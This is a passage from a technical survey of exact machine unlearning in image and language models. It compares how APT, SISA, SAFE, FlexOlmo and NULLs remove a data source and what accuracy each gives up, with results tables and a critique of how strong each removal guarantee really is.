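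Removing data from the first slice would disable every adapter in that copy of the model, so the operator trains several copies with the slices in different orders and uses the copy with the most working adapters. Across 1,000 removal requests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T, and full retraining after each request took 25 times as long as S3T.

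*Pre-Forgettable Models* (Hendrix, Carnemolla et al., 2025) also removes knowledge by dropping a prompt, but its guarantee is much weaker than APT's. Each prompt represents a class, such as one type of blood cell, rather than a data source. The backbone is frozen, but training adjusts all the prompts jointly, along with shared adapters and a shared classifier head.

The model is trained to give the correct label when the prompt for a picture's class is present among several others, and to abstain, by spreading its probability evenly over all the classes, when that prompt is missing. Dropping a class's prompt then makes the model stop recognising that class. On a dataset of eight blood cell types, accuracy on a dropped class averaged 10.5%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other classes was 97.6%.

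Pictures of the dropped class helped to train the shared adapters and head, which stay in use, and the model's tendency to abstain also comes partly from those pictures. Hendrix and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as if the model had never learned the class. One of their experiments suggests that the adapters hold much of what the model learned. When they removed the adapters and kept the prompts, accuracy on blood cells fell to 11.7%. They present this as protection against someone reusing a leaked prompt, but it also means that an operator who deletes only the prompt keeps the adapters that this knowledge depends on.

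Hendrix and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could tell which examples were in the training data, and the attack almost never succeeded. This is good evidence that the model resists that attack. But neither this result nor the low accuracy on dropped classes shows that the removed data have no influence on the weights.

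## The accuracy lost by separate training, and how SAFE recovers part of it

APT can remove a source exactly because each prompt learns from one source and no other, but this separation also costs accuracy. Bowman and colleagues write in their abstract that the combined models come "within 5%" of the paragon, the model trained on all the selected data together. In the body of the paper they limit this to most cases. Their main experiment, which extends the two-shard test to as many as 50 random shards, shows where it holds:

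| Dataset | Paragon | 5 shards | 10 shards | 20 shards | 50 shards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford Flowers | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| Oxford Pets | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Caltech-256 | 91.7% | 90.3% | 89.7% | 88.7% | 87.1% |
| Cub-200 | 86.6% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.9% |
| MIT-67 | 86.2% | 87.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 84.2% |
| Stanford Cars | 81.2% | 59.4% | 52.1% | 45.8% | 39.1% |
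| FGVC-Aircrafts | 71.0% | 56.3% | 49.9% | 45.4% | 36.9% |
| **Average** | 87.0% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 77.3% | 73.9% |

With 20 shards, none of the five in-domain datasets loses more than 3.0 points, so the claim holds for them. Aircrafts loses 25.6 points and Cars loses 35.4. These two datasets lower the average to more than five points below the paragon with only five shards, and to 9.7 points below it with 20. With 50 shards, Cub-200 also falls short of the claimed accuracy, by 1.7 points.

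The accuracy lost depends on how much the backbone can already do, not only on the number of pictures per class. Flowers has 2,040 training pictures in 102 classes, so with 20 shards each prompt trains on about one picture per class, yet the ensemble still reaches 97.6%. Cars has about two per class and reaches 45.8%. A linear classifier head trained on the whole dataset without a prompt scores 98.8% on Flowers but 64.5% on Cars. APT with five shards scores lower than that on Cars, so splitting the data five ways loses more accuracy there than the prompts add.

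### Two controls

Fine-tuning a complete copy of the network on each shard needs more resources than APT and was much less accurate in the paper's experiments. Its average accuracy fell from 88.7% without splitting to 41.5% with 20 shards and 25.6% with 50. Bowman and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which a frozen backbone limits.

The comparison may overstate APT's advantage, though. On Flowers with 20 shards, the fine-tuned copies scored 2.2%, barely above the 1% expected from guessing. They seem more likely to have hardly trained than to have overfitted, and the team did not search for a better learning rate for fine-tuning.

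The other control keeps APT but replaces the backbone with the image encoder of ALBEF, a model pretrained on images and text. Average accuracy without splitting is similar, at 85.7%, but it drops to 67.3% with 20 shards. Accuracy on Cub-200 falls from 78.8% to 46.2%, compared with a loss of only 2.7 points with the original backbone. Under structured attention, the prompts can't change how the backbone represents an image, so they can't make up for a backbone that represents birds poorly. An operator would therefore need to test APT on the intended backbone and data before relying on these figures.

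### Why splitting hurts

Bowman and colleagues suspect that separate training loses accuracy because it misses "synergistic information", which a model can learn from examples together but not from each separately. Suppose that the museum has all the herons and the club has all the egrets. Neither prompt is trained to tell the two apart, and averaging their predictions afterwards does not make up for this. Dukler and colleagues add that a backbone pretrained on similar pictures may already contain this information, so splitting the data loses little. This would explain the contrast between Flowers and Cars, although neither team measured synergistic information directly.

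The table probably understates the loss of accuracy for real data owners, whose collections differ more than random shards do. Achille and colleagues expect a severe loss if each model trains on a single application domain and overfits to it. They expect removals to do less damage if the original model learned from a large core of data that nobody is likely to withdraw. APT's test on CORe50 used eight different settings as its sources, but the published results include no paragon for comparison, so they don't show how much accuracy was lost by training on each source separately.

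### How SAFE links shards

SAFE, short for Synergy Aware Forgetting Ensemble, lets some adapters train on more than one shard. Dukler and colleagues presented it at ICCV, another large computer vision conference, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The operator draws a shard graph, in which each shard is a node. An arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's adapter may also train on B's data.
2. The operator trains an adapter for each shard on that shard and on all the shards its arrows point to.
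3. The service averages the adapters' scores for each new picture.
4. To remove a picture, the operator deletes it and retrains every adapter that used its shard.
5. To remove a whole shard, the operator deletes the shard's own adapter and retrains any others that used its data.

Separate training, as in APT and SISA, corresponds to a graph with no arrows. At the other extreme, a graph with arrows between all the shards amounts to ordinary training, where removing one picture means retraining everything. SAFE lets the operator choose something in between. For example, every shard could have an arrow to a set of vetted or synthetic pictures. All the adapters would benefit, and removals would require no more retraining unless someone withdrew a picture from that set.

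After step 4, every adapter in service has trained only on data the operator may still use, so removal is exact under the same conditions as in APT. Dukler and colleagues note that a graph designed from the data can itself leak information, and that preventing this may require differential privacy.

### What the links cost

The compute needed for a removal depends on how many pictures the affected adapters must be retrained on. Let |S| be the number of pictures in a shard and d the number of shards each adapter trains on, including its own. Suppose |S| = 50 and d = 4, and someone withdraws one picture.

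| Arrangement | Adapters to retrain | Pictures to revisit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No links | 1 | 50 |
| Closed groups of four shards | 4 | 200 |
| Three random links from each shard | about 4 | up to about 800 |

In a closed group, four shards link only to each other. Their four adapters all train on the same 200 pictures, so removing data from one shard means retraining on d|S| pictures. With random links, about three other adapters will also have used the affected shard, each with a different selection of other shards. Together, the four adapters will have used about 13 different shards, or about 650 pictures. Dukler and colleagues prove that the expected amount of retraining with random links grows in proportion to d²|S|, as long as d is small compared with the number of shards. They therefore use closed groups, which give each adapter just as much data but require less retraining when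 data is removed.

SAFE keeps pictures of the same class together because a model learns more from them in combination, even if each group then covers only a few classes. For example, Cub-200 has 5,994 pictures of 200 species. To make 256 groups, the operator first divides the pictures into eight parts, each with all the species in equal proportion, and then divides each part by species into 32 groups. Each group has about 23 pictures, with nearly four of each of about six species. A group of 23 pictures picked at random would show about 22 species, nearly all of them only once.

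Each adapter only has to recognise one class, using the other classes in its group as counterexamples, so it doesn't matter that most species are missing. On MIT-67, grouping by class improved accuracy by more than 15% in some cases, but very narrow groups did worse because each adapter had too few counterexamples. Dukler and colleagues also argue that related classes should be grouped together, though their procedure assigns classes to groups at random.

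### Training hundreds of adapters

The Cub-200 example needs 1,600 adapters, one for each species in each of the eight parts. SAFE keeps them small with a design called InCA, in which each adapter consists of a query vector and a head vector. The query collects information from the image tokens near the end of the frozen backbone, much as an APT prompt does in every layer, and the head vector turns the result into a score for one class. All the adapters share one attention module, whose weights are random and stay frozen, so it cannot leak data between adapters.

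Training must also avoid leaking data between shards. The usual softmax divides each score by a sum over all the classes, which would make one adapter's updates depend on adapters trained on other shards. SAFE avoids this by giving each adapter its own yes-or-no loss and masking out pictures it may not use. The backbone's output for a picture never changes, so the operator can compute it once and store it. Dukler and colleagues could then train hundreds of shards at the same time in under ten minutes on a single GPU.

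Adapters trained on very few pictures may still overfit, so SAFE adds a prototype classifier. This averages the backbone's features over all the pictures of a class and compares a new picture with each average. To remove a picture, the operator subtracts its features from the average, with no retraining. The final score is

SAFE(z) = (1 − λ)·M(z) + λ·Proto(z), with λ = exp(−d|S| / 100),

where z is the backbone's output for the picture, M the ensemble of adapters and Proto the prototype classifier. With 200 pictures per group, the prototypes get about 14% of the weight. With 23, they get 79%.

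### What SAFE recovers

Dukler and colleagues compared SAFE with SISA on seven datasets, using the same backbone and adapters for both. A model trained without splitting the data averaged 85.0% accuracy. For SAFE, the shard counts below are numbers of closed groups, so the methods in each column need about the same retraining after a removal.

| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
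| SAFE | 82.8% | 79.4% | 77.6% |
| SISA | 81.4% | 68.5% | 63.3% |
| SISA with prototypes | 81.4% | 69.3% | 73.8% |
| Prototypes alone | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |

With 256 shards, SAFE recovers about two thirds of the 21.7 points of accuracy that SISA loses. Most of this recovery comes from the grouping, since removing SAFE's prototypes lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 2.5 points at the finer splits. SAFE had a slight advantage because the team tried several graphs for each dataset and reported the best.

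At 256 shards, the prototypes alone, which need no training, come within 0.6 points of SAFE. SAFE's lead comes almost entirely from CIFAR-100, where it scores 80.9% and the prototypes score 71.2%. On Stanford Cars, the prototypes score 41.0% and SAFE scores 36.2%, both far below the unsplit model's 75.7%. An operator who needs such fine splits might reasonably use only prototypes. SAFE seems most useful at coarser splits, such as eight shards, where it beats the prototypes by almost six points.

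These scores cannot be compared directly with APT's, because SAFE uses a backbone more than three times as large (ViT-L/16), different adapters, smaller input images and a partly different set of datasets. Dukler and colleagues did not run APT in their experiments. APT averages 77.3% with 20 shards and SAFE averages 77.6% with 256, but this does not show that SAFE can split data 13 times as finely for the same accuracy.

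### Links between owners

A test on DomainNet-126 is closer to the case where the data has separate owners. The dataset has images of 126 kinds of object in four styles: clip art, sketches, photographs and paintings. With 64 shards, SAFE reached 73.41% accuracy when each group contained a single style and 76.11% when groups could mix styles. Mixing raised SISA's accuracy by a similar amount, from 67.88% to 69.97%. So learning across different sources helps, although grouping by class helped more.

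Despite the gain, mixing styles within groups makes removal harder if each style belongs to a different owner. To remove all the sketches, the operator has to retrain every group that contained one, which could be most of the model. If each group held only one style, the operator could just delete the sketch adapters.

Links also complicate access rights. A restricted user can be served only by adapters that never trained on forbidden data. If the operator has linked the museum's shard to the agency's, a customer without rights to the agency's pictures can't use the museum's adapter either. The operator can instead treat the restriction as a removal request and train replacement adapters for that customer, which Dukler and colleagues say takes seconds with stored backbone outputs. Prototypes that average in the agency's pictures would also have to be recomputed without them. Linking only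 sources with the same access rights would avoid most of this trouble.

### The variant with differential privacy

SAFE-DP reduces the retraining that links cause. Each adapter trains normally on its own shard, but uses data from linked shards under differential privacy. After a removal, the operator drops the affected shard's own adapter and keeps using the linked ones until the accumulated leakage exceeds a chosen budget.

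Removal is then only approximate. In the notation of the exact definition, the requirement becomes

P( U(A(G), G′) ∈ Θ ) ≤ e^α · P( A(G′) ∈ Θ ) + β for every event Θ.

Exact unlearning corresponds to α = β = 0, and both numbers grow with each deletion request. The experiments allowed α to reach 30, where an outcome could be about ten trillion times as likely as it would be after retraining, so the bound guarantees practically nothing. On Stanford Cars, an approximate version that could handle eight requests before full retraining scored 51.0%, compared with 62.1% for exact SAFE with eight shards. Exact SAFE is the better choice for an operator who has promised exact removal.

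### Later approaches

In *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) combine models by adding weights. They replace the network with a linear approximation around its pretrained weights w, so that its output is f(x) + ∇f(x)·Δw and training changes only Δw. Averaging the Δw of several models then gives exactly the same output as averaging their predictions, so one network can replace an ensemble of fifty and takes less compute to run. To remove a shard, the operator subtracts its Δw and rescales the average. This removal is exact by construction, but the shards still can't learn from each other, which is the problem SAFE addresses. Average accuracy on seven datasets fell from 84.3% unsplit to 75.7% with 50 shards, and accuracy on Cars fell from 67.2% to 41.5%.

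*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies separate training to language models. Each data owner takes a frozen public model with 7 billion parameters and trains an additional module, called an expert, alongside it. Because every expert is trained to work with the same public model, the operator can combine them without joint training, and a router picks experts for each piece of text at each layer. With four data sources, the combined model averaged 47.8% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 51.5% for a similar model trained jointly on the same data with twice the computation. Deleting an expert and its router entry removes its data exactly if the operator skips an optional step. That step tunes the whole router on public texts chosen to resemble each owner's private data, so the remaining entries can keep a trace of a deleted source. Skipping it lowers the average to 46.7%.

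Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, object that separate modules prevent a model from learning jointly from its sources. Their design, NULLs, has shared neurons that are active for every text and a pool of "sink" neurons, of which each source uses its own small random selection. Facts found in only one source tend to be stored in its sinks, because fewer other texts interfere with them there. The operator removes a source by switching off its sinks. In a model trained on Wikipedia, with each of about six million articles as a source, switching off an article's sinks closely matched retraining without the article, and the model kept facts that also appeared elsewhere. Its general ability was about the same as a standard model's. But every source also trains the shared neurons, and Ghosal and colleagues found slight leakage into them, so the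 design does not guarantee exact removal. Their models had only a billion parameters, and they did not test whether the separation holds in much larger ones.
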